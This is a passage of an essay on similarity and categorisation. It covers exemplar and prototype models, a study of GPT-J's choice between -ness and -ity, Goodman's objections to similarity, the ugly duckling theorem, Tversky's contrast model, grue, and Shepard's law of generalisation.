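Smith and Minda also argued that exemplar models fitted the 30 data sets better only because they predict that people will do better on the figures they trained on than on new ones. Other models fitted equally well once they could predict this too. Medin and Schaffer's own results partly support this argument. They had adjusted the rival model, which adds up evidence from separate features, to allow for people remembering particular figures. Its predictions then correlated with people's answers in the final test at 0.79 for the shapes and 0.89 for the faces, compared with 0.81 and 0.92 for the context model. The context model's advantage was clearer for errors during learning, where its correlation for the shapes was 0.99 and the rival model's was 0.81. Finally, Smith and Minda reported that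 people did not show the advantage for 1010 over 1110 across the 30 data sets as a whole.

Nosofsky (2000), in *Exemplar representation without generalization?*, replied that many of the 30 data sets came from experiments that could not distinguish the models. In some, people had not really learned the 5-4 structure. For example, six sets came from a study that also trained people on the individual feature values typical of each category. Such extra training cases change an exemplar model's predictions, so the lack of an advantage for 1010 in these experiments is not evidence against the model.

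Nosofsky also objected to the kind of memory that Smith and Minda had added to their prototype model. It was all-or-none, so remembering a figure helped people classify only that figure, which he thought implausible and too limited. This matters for how concepts extend, because it leaves the prototype alone to determine how a new case is classified. In Nosofsky's model, the memory that helps someone recognise an old case also makes them more likely to put similar new cases in its category.

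Vanpaemel, Pattyn and Storms, in *Yet Another Look at Thirty Categorization Results*, pointed out that a learner could do something between storing one average per category and remembering every member separately. For instance, a learner might average 1010 with 1011 and remember the other three A figures individually. There are 52 ways to divide the five A figures into groups and 15 ways to divide the four B figures, which makes 780 possible models, with the prototype model at one end and the exemplar model at the other. Vanpaemel and colleagues fitted all 780 to each of the 30 data sets.

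The exemplar model was the best of the 780 for only two of the data sets, but it had the best average rank overall. The prototype model was never the best and came 155th on average. When Vanpaemel and colleagues left out the ten sets whose design was in doubt, the exemplar model was still first and the prototype model fell to 305th. The exemplar model even came first across three sets in which the experimenters had told people to use a prototype or a rule. But across the three sets in which people had to answer against a deadline, the prototype model came second and the exemplar model 81st. People under time pressure may rely on something cruder than comparison with everything they remember.

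These results show that the exemplar model accounts well for how people learn the 5-4 structure, but critics can still object that the structure is unusual. Later experiments have used other categories. Levering, Conaway and Kurtz (2020) compared categories that a weighted sum of the features can separate with ones that no such sum can. If people relied on prototypes alone, they should have found the second kind much harder, but they learned it more easily. Exemplar models could explain this, and so could some models that form more complicated summaries than a single average.

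Homa and colleagues posed the opposite challenge in 2019 by training people on dot patterns without ever showing the same pattern twice. Memorising individual patterns would seem to be of little use in that task, and they argued that their results were a severe problem for exemplar models. Hu and Nosofsky (2022) answered with an exemplar-based explanation in *Exemplar-Model Account of Categorization and Recognition When Training Instances Never Repeat*. An exemplar model doesn't need repetition, since a pattern seen once can still help classify others that resemble it. Whether people retain so many patterns after seeing each only once is a harder question.

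### Photographs of familiar things

Medin later complained in *Comments on models and categorization theories* (2010) that this research had become too narrow, with researchers mostly teaching undergraduates two categories of meaningless figures in under an hour. Most models also treated stimulus features as fixed and let only their weights vary, which he called a convenient assumption for comparing models. A photograph of a dog doesn't come with a list of four features, so a model needs some other way to determine what it resembles.

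In *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks and cognitive models* (2020), Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths fitted prototype and exemplar models to more than 500,000 human judgements of 10,000 small photographs, in ten categories such as cats, dogs, ships and trucks. They took each photograph's coordinates from image-recognition networks, which convert a photograph into a long list of numbers before naming what is in it. The best predictions came from models that used rich features and could adjust how much each one counted. But the exemplar models had lost most of their advantage, and simple prototype models did about as well.

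One reason may be that training has already separated the categories. As a network learns to tell cats from dogs, the lists of numbers it uses to represent cats become more like each other and less like those for dogs. Once each category forms a compact cluster, comparing a new case with the category's average will usually classify it the same way as comparing it with individual members. In the 5-4 structure, the two categories are so intermixed that an average misrepresents them. The two results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that the choice between prototypes and exemplars matters less when cases are compared in respects that suit the categories well.

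The photographs are a weaker test of memory, though, because people had known cats and ships since childhood and nobody could say which ones they remembered. The models had to use a collection of images in place of those memories. The features also came from networks that are rival theories of how categories are learned. Singh, Peterson, Battleday and Griffiths raised this problem in *End-to-end deep prototype and exemplar models for predicting human behavior* (2020). They built networks that learned their features and their prototypes or exemplars together, directly from the images, and these matched human judgements better than ordinary networks did.

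### Nouns from invented adjectives

Researchers have used the Generalized Context Model to study language models as well as people. English forms nouns from adjectives with *-ness* or *-ity*. Adjectives in *-able* nearly always take *-ity*, as in *availability*, and those in *-ish* nearly always take *-ness*, as in *selfishness*. Adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous* vary. *Sensitive* gives *sensitivity* but *aggressive* usually gives *aggressiveness*, and *curious* gives *curiosity* but *serious* gives *seriousness*.

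In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (2025), Hofmann, Weissweiler, Mortensen and colleagues studied how a language model chooses a suffix to turn an unfamiliar adjective into a noun. They used GPT-J, a 2021 model that is tiny by current standards but has public training text. They invented adjectives such as *friquish* and *cormasive* and recorded which noun GPT-J gave a higher probability. They also fitted two simpler models to adjectives and nouns from GPT-J's training text. One learned rules for applying a suffix to words of a certain form. The other, the Generalized Context Model, compared each invented adjective with stored adjectives and favoured the suffix of those most similar to it.

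For the regular endings, both models predicted GPT-J's choices equally well, which is expected because a rule and a set of similar examples lead to the same suffix. For the variable endings, the analogical model was much better. GPT-J's preferences also depended on how often words appeared in its training text, even among the regular adjectives. A rule that adds *-ity* to anything ending in *-able* would treat common and rare words the same way. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that GPT-J was not using rules for this task, and that its behaviour pointed to comparison with stored examples.

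The first conclusion is safer than the second. The results count strongly against the kind of rules tested, but a network could behave as if it were comparing an adjective with stored words without storing any of them separately. By Hahn and Chater's criterion, such a network would be using resemblance only if it actually made the comparison. An invented adjective is also an unusually simple test of resemblance, because it has no established meaning and other words can resemble it almost only in form.

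Even after settling which similarities count, one still had to decide what counts as one training case. The analogical model matched GPT-J best when it counted every occurrence of a word separately, which gave common adjectives far more influence than rare ones. People seem to count a word more or less once, however often they have heard it. Two learners could therefore agree about which words resemble *cormasive* but form different nouns from it, if the closest matches were a few very common words with one suffix and many rare words with the other.

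## Baggage at an airport: Goodman's objection that similarity needs a respect

In the experiments with coloured shapes and semicircles, the experimenters chose the respects in which the figures could differ, and the learners only had to divide their attention among those respects. For most things, nobody has chosen the respects in advance. Goodman gives the example of luggage at an airport check-in. A spectator may notice the shape, size, colour and material of the bags, and even their make. The pilot cares more about their weight, and a passenger about where they are going and who owns them. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them, and when, as well as on what the bags have in common.

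Suppose there are four bags.

| Bag | Appearance | Weight | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | black hard-shell suitcase | 23 kg | Oslo |
| 2 | black hard-shell suitcase | 9 kg | Lisbon |
| 3 | orange rucksack | 22 kg | Cairo |
| 4 | grey holdall | 12 kg | Oslo |

The bag most like bag 1 is bag 2 for the spectator, bag 3 for the pilot and bag 4 for the passenger. Someone who cares about both weight and destination must decide how much each counts. If a different destination counts as much as 5 kg, bag 3 is 6 away from bag 1 and bag 4 is 11 away, so bag 3 is the better match. If it counts as 15 kg, bag 3 is 16 away and bag 4 is still 11 away, so bag 4 is better.

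Suppose someone points to bag 1 and tells a new baggage handler to put bags like that one on the first trolley. Each of the other three bags is like it in some way, and the handler can't find out which way matters by examining bag 1 more closely.

The respect that matters can also change quickly. In another of Goodman's examples, two glasses hold a colourless liquid and a third holds a bright red one. The two colourless liquids seem more alike, judged by colour. But one is water and the other is hydrochloric acid, while the red liquid is water with vegetable dye. Goodman is thirsty in the example, so the respect that matters to him is whether a liquid is safe to drink, and in that respect the plain water is more like the red water than the acid.

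### The seven strictures

These examples come near the end of an essay, first published in 1970, in which Goodman makes seven complaints, or "strictures", about similarity. Each concerns something philosophers had hoped similarity would explain.

| What similarity was supposed to explain | Goodman's objection |
|---|---|
| Why a picture represents its subject | Two coins of the same kind are very alike, but neither is a picture of the other |
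| Why two marks are the same letter | A printed "a" looks more like "d" than like "A" |
| Why two events are the same symphony, action or experiment | Two performances can sound very different and still follow the same score |
| Why metaphors are true | A soft sound resembles soft materials in some way, but so does every other sound |
| Why we predict one thing and not another | Whatever the next measurement is, some curve passes through it and all the earlier ones |
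| What qualities are | Three two-coloured discs can resemble one another in pairs without sharing a colour |
| How alike two things are, by counting what they share | Any two things share equally many properties |

The complaint about letters applies to concepts too, because people learn *the letter a* from examples and then recognise it in unfamiliar handwriting. It is very hard to say in what relevant respect "a" and "A" are alike. Goodman rejects the suggestion that two marks are the same letter if one can be stretched into the other without cutting or joining. A capital R would pass this test for being an A, since both are a loop with two legs, while a stencilled A with gaps would fail. He concludes that the best we can do is to say that all a's are alike in being a's, which only means that all a's are a's.

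Whether two actions count as the same depends on our interests. If you swat a fly in the middle of a dance and someone says "Do that again", you might ask whether they want you to swat another fly or repeat the dance step. Scientists have the same difficulty with experiments, because they need at least part of a theory before they can tell whether they have repeated an experiment or done a different one.

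In his discussion of metaphor, Goodman makes a suggestion that would be more damaging to resemblance accounts of concepts. We would normally say that people call some sounds soft because the sounds resemble soft materials. He thinks it may be just as good to say that the sounds and the materials are alike because we call both soft, and that the same may be true when we use words literally. If so, ring-a-ring-a-roses resembles chess because we call both games, and the resemblance can't explain why we call them games. This can't be true of every resemblance. The letter strings that Rosch and Mervis invented had letters in common before any student had learned to categorize them, although Rosch and Mervis had decided that the strings should share letters.

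### Empty without a respect, superfluous with one

Goodman objects that "similar" is true of any two things unless we name the respect in which they are similar, and that once we name it, the word is superfluous. For example, to say that bags 1 and 4 are similar in both going to Oslo is just to say that both are going to Oslo. The idea that any two things are similar is at least as old as Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*, in which the sophist Protagoras remarks that even black and white are alike in some way, and adds that it isn't fair to call things alike because of some small resemblance.

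Goodman compares similarity with motion. "The suitcase is moving" is incomplete until we say whether it is moving relative to the floor or to the conveyor belt. We still need the word "moving" after adding this, but once we say in what respect two suitcases are similar, we no longer need the word "similar". He therefore thinks "is similar to" is little more than a blank that we have to fill in differently each time.

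This argument works well for properties that a thing either has or lacks, but less well for matters of degree. If we say that bag 3 is closer to bag 1 in weight than bag 4 is, we are comparing two differences, 1 kg and 11 kg, not saying that any two of the bags share a property. Goodman anticipates this reply and answers it with an example from music. Middle C has a frequency of about 262 hertz, the D next to it about 294, and the C an octave higher about 523. Middle C is much closer in frequency to D, but in an obvious sense it is more like the other C. So it isn't enough to say that we are comparing notes by pitch, because there is more than one legitimate way to arrange pitches.

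Goodman thinks psychologists' maps of how things look or sound don't settle the matter either. In his view, such experiments create a standard of similarity more than they discover one, because nobody can specify the ordinary conditions the laboratory is supposed to represent. This seems too pessimistic about Nosofsky's maps of the semicircles. The maps came from a task in which people identified the figures, but they also helped predict how people sorted them, so they were probably not just a product of the first task. Still, both tasks used the same figures in the same kind of laboratory.

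### The ugly duckling theorem

If we measured similarity by counting all the properties two things share, instead of choosing which respects matter, everything would be equally similar to everything else. The physicist Satosi Watanabe published a proof of this in 1969 and called it the *ugly duckling theorem*, because it implies that a swan and a duckling are as alike as two swans.

The proof treats every class of objects as a property, which the members of the class have and other things lack. To form a class from n objects, we either include or leave out each object, so there are 2ⁿ classes, counting the one with no members. Any two objects, a and b, share one property for each class that contains both. To form such a class, we must include a and b, so we can decide only about the other n − 2 objects. Therefore a and b share 2ⁿ⁻² properties, and this number is the same whichever two objects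 we choose.

With the four bags, there are 16 classes, and each pair of bags shares 2², or 4, of them.

| Pair | Classes that contain both |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 4} |
| 1 and 3 | {1, 3}, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 4} |
| 2 and 3 | {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 4} |

The other three pairs also share four classes each. By this count, the two black suitcases are no more alike than a black suitcase and an orange rucksack.

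Counting differences doesn't help. Four classes contain bag 1 but not bag 2, four contain bag 2 but not bag 1, and four contain neither, and these counts are also the same for every pair. Giving rare properties more weight than common ones doesn't help either. Every pair shares one class with two members, two classes with three members and one class with four, so any weighting that depends only on the size of a class also produces a tie.

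The same arithmetic makes it impossible to learn from examples. Suppose a learner knows that a concept applies to bags 1 and 2, and treats every class containing both as equally likely to be the concept's extension. Two of the four possible classes contain bag 3, so the chance that the concept applies to bag 3 is one half. The same is true of bag 4. However many training cases the learner sees, the chance for each new case stays at one half.

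The theorem assumes that there are finitely many objects, that every class counts as a property, that classes with the same members count as the same property, and that how alike two things are depends only on how many properties they share. Goodman argues that the counts are still equal in an infinite universe, because any two things there share infinitely many properties. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022), calls the conclusion absurd and considers whether to question what the proof assumes about infinity, accept only some classes as properties, or deny that resemblance is measured by counting shared properties.

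Few people would want to count every class. The class {2, 3}, for example, contains a black suitcase and an orange rucksack. Its members are the bags that are either orange or lighter than 10 kg, which doesn't sound like a genuine property. If we count only being black, weighing over 20 kg and going to Oslo, bag 1 shares a property with each of the other bags and no other pair shares anything, so some pairs are more alike than others. But this result depends on our choosing three of the 16 classes and ignoring the rest. In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe treated the theorem and Goodman's puzzle about predicting the colour of emeralds as examples of one kind of relativity, which arises from logic and language. The question is then whether some classes matter more than others in nature, independently of our choice.

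### The contrast model

People don't consider every class, of course. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, gave a theory of what they do instead. On his *contrast model*, a person represents each thing by a limited set of features, and judges similarity by weighing the features two things share against those that only one of them has. If A is the set of features of a, and B the set of features of b, then the similarity of a to b is

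s(a, b) = θf(A and B) − αf(A but not B) − βf(B but not A)

Here f measures how prominent a set of features is, and the nonnegative numbers θ, α and β weight the shared features and the two sets of unshared features.

Short lists of features can predict similarity judgements quite well. Tversky asked 40 people to list features of 12 vehicles, such as a bus, a raft and a sled, and 48 others to rate how similar each pair was. Twelve objects form 4,096 classes, and every pair shares 1,024 of them. People listed only 324 features, 100 of which belonged to more than one vehicle. The numbers of shared and unshared features together had a correlation of 0.72 with the similarity ratings. The correlation rose to 0.87 when the calculation also took account of how many people had mentioned each feature.

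The model also explains why the order of a comparison can matter. Tversky asked 69 Israeli students which of two statements they preferred, and 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" over "Red China is similar to North Korea". Other students rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, and their ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first. A distance can't behave like this, because it is the same in both directions. The contrast model produces this difference if people focus more on the first thing mentioned, so that α is greater than β. Suppose the shared features measure 3, North Korea's own features 1 and China's own features 5, with θ = 2, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 6 − 0.8 − 1, or 4.2, while that of China to North Korea is 6 − 4 − 0.2, or 1.8. However, later research found such differences in ratings only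 under rather special conditions.

People may also change the respect in which they judge similarity from one comparison to the next. In an example Tversky adapts from William James, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because both were communist, but Jamaica and Russia are hardly similar. If similarity were closeness in one fixed space, Jamaica and Russia could be no further apart than the sum of their distances from Cuba.

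Similarity judgments also depend on the question asked. Some students chose which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and others chose which was more different. In the first group, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal as the more similar pair, and in the second, 70% chose the Germanies as the more different pair. Tversky's explanation is that people give more weight to shared features when they judge similarity than when they judge difference, and that his students knew more of both the shared and the distinguishing features of the Germanies.

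### Austria and its neighbours

An experiment by Tversky bears most directly on Goodman's objection. He gave two groups of 35 students a list of three countries and asked which was most similar to Austria. The only difference between the groups was one country on the list.

| List | Sweden | Hungary | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Poland, Hungary | 49% | 36% | Poland, 15% |
| Sweden, Norway, Hungary | 14% | 60% | Norway, 26% |

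Sweden was the most popular choice as the country most similar to Austria when the list included Poland, but Hungary was the most popular when Norway replaced Poland. Tversky thought that people group the countries they see and then give more weight to the features that separate the groups. Poland and Hungary were both communist, so the first list divides neatly by political system, which puts Austria with Sweden. The second list divides better by geography, which puts Austria with Hungary. Other students, who only sorted the four countries into groups, put Austria with Sweden 60% of the time when Poland was included and with Hungary 96% of the time when Norway was included instead.

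Alternatively, Norway may just take votes from Sweden, as a second candidate with similar policies would, without changing anyone's opinion of how similar Austria is to Sweden or Hungary. This could account for much of the result. If everyone who chose Norway preferred Sweden to Hungary, then 40% of the group that saw Norway had that preference, compared with at least 49% of the group that saw Poland. That leaves a difference of 9 percentage points, or about three students.

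Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, tested this by repeating the experiment with 20 pairs of lists. After choosing the most similar country, people ranked all three. If Norway only draws choices away from Sweden, its presence should not affect whether people rank Sweden above Hungary. The choices shifted in the direction Tversky had found, by an average of 7.8 percentage points among Dutch students and 4.4 among American online workers. The rankings shifted by −1.2 and 1.2 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

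Evers and Lakens also repeated an experiment of Tversky's that used drawings of faces. The rankings still shifted by 17.5 points in one of their two groups, but hardly at all in the other. When they combined all four studies, they found no reliable effect after removing the effect of vote-splitting. The Austria experiment is therefore poor evidence that the alternatives change which respects people use, although the alternatives may have this effect when people compare things they can see.

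Context also affects similarity judgments that don't involve choosing between alternatives. Tversky found that people rated neighbouring European countries as more similar when the list also contained pairs of American countries, presumably because "European" then distinguished some pairs from others. Medin and colleagues cite research in which people judged a raccoon and a snake to be much more similar when thinking about pets.

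The contrast model can describe all of this by changing f, θ, α and β, but this flexibility is also its main limitation as a reply to Goodman. Tversky acknowledges that the list of features comes from an earlier process, in which people select what is relevant from everything they know, and Goodman's question is about that process. *Features of Similarity* partly addresses it by suggesting that features count for more when they are vivid or help to group things, but the model still has to start from a set of features.

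*On the similarity of features* raises the objection that even features depend on judgements of similarity. If we say that a zebra and a barber's pole are both striped, we have already decided that their stripes are similar enough. If so, we can't first list the features and then use them to work out which things are similar.

### A space for each respect

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors defends a version of the older idea that similarity is closeness in a space. In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), he gives each respect, such as colour, shape or taste, its own space. A context selects some of these spaces and can stretch their axes. The pilot and the spectator at the airport use different spaces, and each can say exactly how far apart two bags are in their own space.

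Gärdenfors combines these spaces with the prototype account of concepts. Each colour word, for example, applies to the points in colour space that are closer to its prototype than to any other. Regions formed this way have no dents or gaps, so anything between two shades of red is also red. He thinks natural concepts generally have such regions.

This is a good answer to the charge that similarity is superfluous once we name the respect. Two shades just either side of the boundary of red can be almost indistinguishable, and so very similar in colour, without sharing any colour that we have a word for. Similarity also helps explain why a shade is red, because distances from the prototypes determine which shades are.

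But someone still has to choose the space. If we arrange notes in a line by frequency, D and the other notes separate the C's, so the C's don't form a single region. If we arrange them in a circle, with each octave returning to the same place, all the C's are at one point. Whether *C* looks like a natural concept therefore depends on the arrangement. Stretching an axis also moves the boundaries between categories, just as changing the weights of size and shade moved the conflict case from one category to the other. The space, its axes and the prototypes together determine these boundaries, but the training cases supply only the prototypes.

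### Respects that come from the comparison

Medin and colleagues accept that similarity needs respects, but they think people find those respects while comparing things, so something else doesn't always have to supply them. They say that similarity, which Goodman had called a chameleon, is more like two chameleons yoked together, each limiting what the other can do.

In one of their experiments, 24 students compared drawings, some of them ambiguous. One was a comb-like figure with three clear prongs and a bent projection that could be a fourth. Students who compared it with a figure that clearly had three prongs tended to describe both as having three, while those who compared it with a four-pronged figure tended to count four on both. On average, each ambiguous drawing received about 16 descriptions that agreed with the figure beside it and 5 that didn't. The comparison affected which features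 the drawing seemed to have, as well as how much they counted. With unambiguous drawings, people were more likely to mention features that set the two figures apart.

The direction of a comparison also affected which shared features students mentioned. Students were more likely to say that dogs and cows both live on farms when asked how similar dogs are to cows than when asked how similar cows are to dogs. Overall, they mentioned slightly more features that were especially typical of the second thing (368) than of the first (312), counting only those on which both judges agreed. Medin and colleagues told the students to consider the second thing first, but they report that a later study without this instruction found the same tendency.

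In a third experiment, 63 students rated pairs of words from 1 to 9 for similarity. When they saw the pairs separately, they rated sunrise and sunset at 4.6, and sunrise and sunbeam at 5.2. When they saw all three words together, the ratings were 6.4 and 5.7, so sunset became the better match for sunrise. Medin and colleagues suggest that people who see a pair of opposites alone notice the one way they differ, and that a third word draws attention to what the opposites have in common. The order reversed in only two of the eight sets, but the ratings moved in the same direction in seven.

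Respects of similarity that emerge during a comparison are a problem for anyone who wants the training cases to determine a concept's extension. If *things like a sunrise* were a category, whether a sunset or a sunbeam was the clearer member would depend on whether someone judged the two separately or together.

However, several training cases together can also narrow down which respects count. Medin and colleagues found that people judged Doberman pinschers to be more like raccoons than like sharks. But when other people chose between two groups of animals, they put Dobermans with boars, lions and sharks rather than with boars, lions and raccoons. The groups differ only in the shark and the raccoon, so adding up separate similarities can't easily explain this choice. Boars, lions and sharks are all ferocious, though, and so are Dobermans.

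A learner can notice such a pattern without anyone naming it, which the single suitcase in the baggage example didn't allow. But boars, lions and sharks are also much larger than raccoons. A Doberman is both fierce and fairly large, so we can't use it to find out which of these respects people were using. We could use a cow, which is large and placid, and a weasel, which is small and fierce, but the three training animals don't determine which of those two belongs. Medin and colleagues leave open whether comparison has an important role in categorisation, and allow that whatever determines the respects may provide most of the explanation.

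### Whether a context makes an answer correct

Some philosophers have concluded from this work that Goodman gave up on similarity too soon. They agree that similarity depends on context, but deny that this makes it useless. If a context can determine which properties matter and how much, it can also determine how similar two things are. Goodman's argument doesn't rule this out, and Tversky and Gärdenfors each show how to state it precisely.

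Goodman would accept a good deal of this. He says that similarity is perfectly definite in the circumstances of ordinary conversation, and that being relative is not a defect, since motion is relative too and physics still uses it. He objects to taking similarity out of those circumstances and using it to explain how we classify things. The replies do weaken his claim that the word "similar" is superfluous. Medin and colleagues point out that a list of respects doesn't explain how people combine them into one judgement, which also needs explaining. They add that it can be useful to call two things similar without saying how. If someone tells you only that quaggas are similar to zebras, you will probably expect quaggas to have hooves, and be less sure about stripes.

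But explaining how people choose respects doesn't show that they choose correctly. The experiments with countries couldn't have shown this, because there is no right answer to which country is most like Austria. Tversky describes his axioms as "descriptive rather than prescriptive", unlike those of expected utility theory, which are about how a rational person should choose. The context also didn't lead everyone to the same answer. Among the students who saw Poland on the list, about half chose Sweden and over a third chose Hungary. They had the same alternatives and the same instructions, so their disagreement came from differences between the students themselves.

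A purpose can make one choice of respects better than another. Medin and colleagues cite research in which beginners sorted physics problems by superficial features, while experts sorted them by underlying principles. The experts' choice is better for solving the problems, because problems that use the same principle have similar solutions. In the same way, if the first trolley at the airport is for the flight to Oslo, the handler should put bag 4 on it and leave the other black suitcase behind. But a handler who knows this can just read the labels and no longer needs to compare bags with bag 1, as we would expect from Goodman's argument.

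Resemblance is more useful when the property that matters is hidden. Medin and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar snake, which it makes sense to avoid if it looks more like a rattlesnake than a garter snake. Similarity helps here because nobody can see whether a snake is venomous, and the answer doesn't depend on who is comparing the snakes. Biologists could even test enough snakes to find out whether head shape should count for more than colour. People who disagree about whether a share-trading app is a game can't settle the question by testing, because they may already know everything about the app.

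## Green emeralds: whether some respects are privileged by nature

Biologists can test snakes to find out whether head shape or colour better predicts venom, but they must still assume that untested snakes are like the tested ones. Goodman used an invented word, "grue", to argue that this assumption is not enough to predict new cases, because a new case can resemble the old ones in ways that lead to opposite predictions.

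### Green and grue

Suppose that every emerald anyone has examined so far is green, and choose a future date, such as the start of 2050. A thing is *grue* if either

- someone examines it before 2050 and it is green, or
- nobody examines it before 2050 and it is blue.

| Emerald | Green? | Grue? |
|---|---|---|
| Green, examined in 1990 | yes | yes |
| Green, first examined in 2049 | yes | yes |
| Green, first examined in 2051 | yes | no |
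| Blue, first examined in 2051 | no | yes |

The puzzle does not require any emerald to change colour. The emerald examined in 1990 is both green and grue, and will still be both in 2051. The two words differ only in how they apply to things that nobody examines before 2050.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) describes an imaginary gemologist whose notebook records each emerald as green. Each entry would still be true if it said "grue" instead. The notebook therefore fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", although the two predict different colours for the first emerald examined in 2050. Examining more emeralds before then won't decide between them, because each one will fit both. We could invent any number of similar words with other colours and dates. Training data in machine learning can also fit two concepts, as in a case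 described later.

The puzzle is about the meaning of words as well as prediction. Suppose a teacher explains a foreign word in 2026 by pointing to grass, limes and emeralds. If someone finds a green stone in 2051, everyone can see its colour, but the examples don't determine whether the word applies to it.

We can't show that greenness should have more weight than grueness by saying that green things resemble one another and grue things don't, because that already assumes the greater weight. A green emerald first examined in 2051 resembles the old ones in being green, and a blue one resembles them in being grue. Suppose greenness and grueness are two respects with weights w₁ and w₂. The green emerald differs from the old ones only in grueness, so its distance from them is w₂. The blue emerald differs only in greenness, so its distance is w₁. The green one is closer only if w₁ is greater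 than w₂.

Another reply is that "grue" isn't a proper description because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered with a second word, "bleen", which applies to blue things that someone examines before 2050 and to green things that nobody examines before then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define our words in terms of theirs, and our words would then be the ones whose definitions mention a date. For them, a thing is green if it is grue and someone examines it before 2050, or if it is bleen and nobody does.

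One remaining difference is that people can recognise green things without a calendar but would need one to recognise grue things. This may well be why nobody uses the word "grue". But it is a fact about human eyes, and we would still need a reason to expect unexamined emeralds to match the examined ones in the respect our eyes detect.

### The record of past use

In *The New Riddle of Induction*, Goodman argues that the task for philosophers is to define the difference between valid and invalid predictions. He didn't think they could prove that the next emerald will be green. He compares the task with defining "tree". We look for a definition that fits the things people already call trees, then use it to decide cases that usage hasn't settled. Sometimes we accept a definition that conflicts with usage, such as a definition of "fish" that excludes whales. Rules of prediction and particular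 predictions support each other in the same way. We amend a rule if it leads to a prediction we refuse to accept, but if we refuse to amend the rule, we reject the prediction.

Goodman's own rule relies on *entrenchment*, which is how often people have used a word, or another word for the same things, to make predictions. People have used "green" in many predictions and "grue" in almost none. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict, the one with the better entrenched word overrides the other. A hypothesis is *projectible*, meaning that we may extend it to new cases, if it has supporting instances, no counterexamples and cases left to examine, and every conflicting hypothesis is overridden.

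This rule doesn't always give an answer. Suppose every round sweet you've tried from a shop tasted of mint and every red one tasted of cherry, and you now pick up a sweet that is both round and red. "Round" and "red" are both thoroughly entrenched, so neither hypothesis overrides the other. Goodman calls hypotheses in this position *nonprojectible*. His theory implies that, in such a conflict, the training cases and the history of our language don't determine which taste to expect, even when taken together.

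Critics usually object that entrenchment seems too accidental to justify anything. If our ancestors had always talked about grue things, then by Goodman's rule we should expect blue emeralds in 2050. The past success of "green" doesn't answer this objection, because predictions about grue emeralds would have come true just as often so far. Goodman would probably reply that we can't assess predictions from outside all human practice, and that the same is true of logic. That is a reasonable view of justification, but it means that a verdict on a new case can be correct only relative to a practice, so a community with a different history could extend the same training cases differently without making a mistake.

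### An innate sense of similarity

W. V. Quine gave a more biological answer in his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds". In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*, he says that an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. He thinks some standard of similarity must be innate. An animal without one would find all stimuli equally alike, as in the ugly duckling theorem, and could never form a habit.

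This explains why people learn "green" and not "grue", but not why the things they find similar should behave similarly. Quine's answer, reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), is natural selection. Animals that group things in ways that fit the regularities of nature make better predictions, and so presumably leave more descendants. The innate standard changes as people grow up, and science eventually replaces it with standards based on theories. For example, a whale looks like a fish, but biologists group it with cows because of its lungs and ancestry.

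Natural selection can't have favored green over grue, however, if the date in the definition is still in the future. An animal that expected grue things to stay grue would have behaved exactly like our ancestors and survived just as well. To conclude that our sense of similarity will keep working after 2050, we have to assume that what worked in the past will continue to work, and describe what worked using "green" rather than "grue". Quine accepted this kind of circularity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he thought philosophers had no standpoint outside science from which to set standards for it, and that the study of knowledge was itself part of natural science.

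Selection also favours whatever is useful to an animal, and animals have rarely needed to classify gemstones. But Quine's account allows for error and correction, which are harder to explain by entrenchment alone. Someone who calls a whale a fish is wrong by the standards that science later adopts, even if everyone around them agrees.

Even if nature privileges some respects of similarity, some new cases may have no yes-or-no answer. Hubálek (2025) quotes a note in which Quine wrote that relative similarity is objective but natural kinds are not. Quine added that people project kinds onto the world to suit their words, and that words are vague and apply by degrees. On that view, a new animal could objectively be more like one species than another, even if there is no fact about whether it is similar enough to belong.

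### Shepard's law

Shepard turned the idea of an innate sense of similarity into a formula. People and animals that learn a response to one stimulus respond less to others the farther those are from it, and the decline is close to exponential (summarised in Shepard and Kannappan's 1990 paper, *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*). The distances come from a map like the one Nosofsky made of the semicircles. Very different animals show similar curves. According to *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization*, bees' responses decline this way whether a place differs from the rewarded one in its distance or its direction from a landmark.

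In 1987 Shepard argued that any sensible learner should generalise in this way. Suppose a bird eats a beetle 10 millimetres long and is sick. The bird can assume that harmful beetles fall within some range of lengths, without knowing where the range begins or ends. The chance that another beetle is harmful is then the chance that a range containing the first beetle's length also contains the second's.

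If the range is s millimetres wide and could equally well lie anywhere that includes 10, the chance that it also includes a beetle d millimetres longer is 1 − d/s, or zero if d is greater than s. The bird doesn't know s, so it has to average over the possible widths. The table shows this calculation for three widths that the bird considers equally likely.

| Difference in length | Range 2 mm wide | Range 4 mm wide | Range 8 mm wide | Average |
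|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 mm | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 2 mm | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 4 mm | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 6 mm | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 8 mm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average falls steeply at first, as the narrow ranges drop out, and more slowly once only the wide range is left. If every width is possible, the average follows a smooth curve. For example, if width s has probability density s·exp(−s), the average is exactly exp(−d), the formula exemplar models use. Shepard found that the curve stays close to this shape under many other assumptions about width, as long as the learner has no prior opinion about where the range lies.

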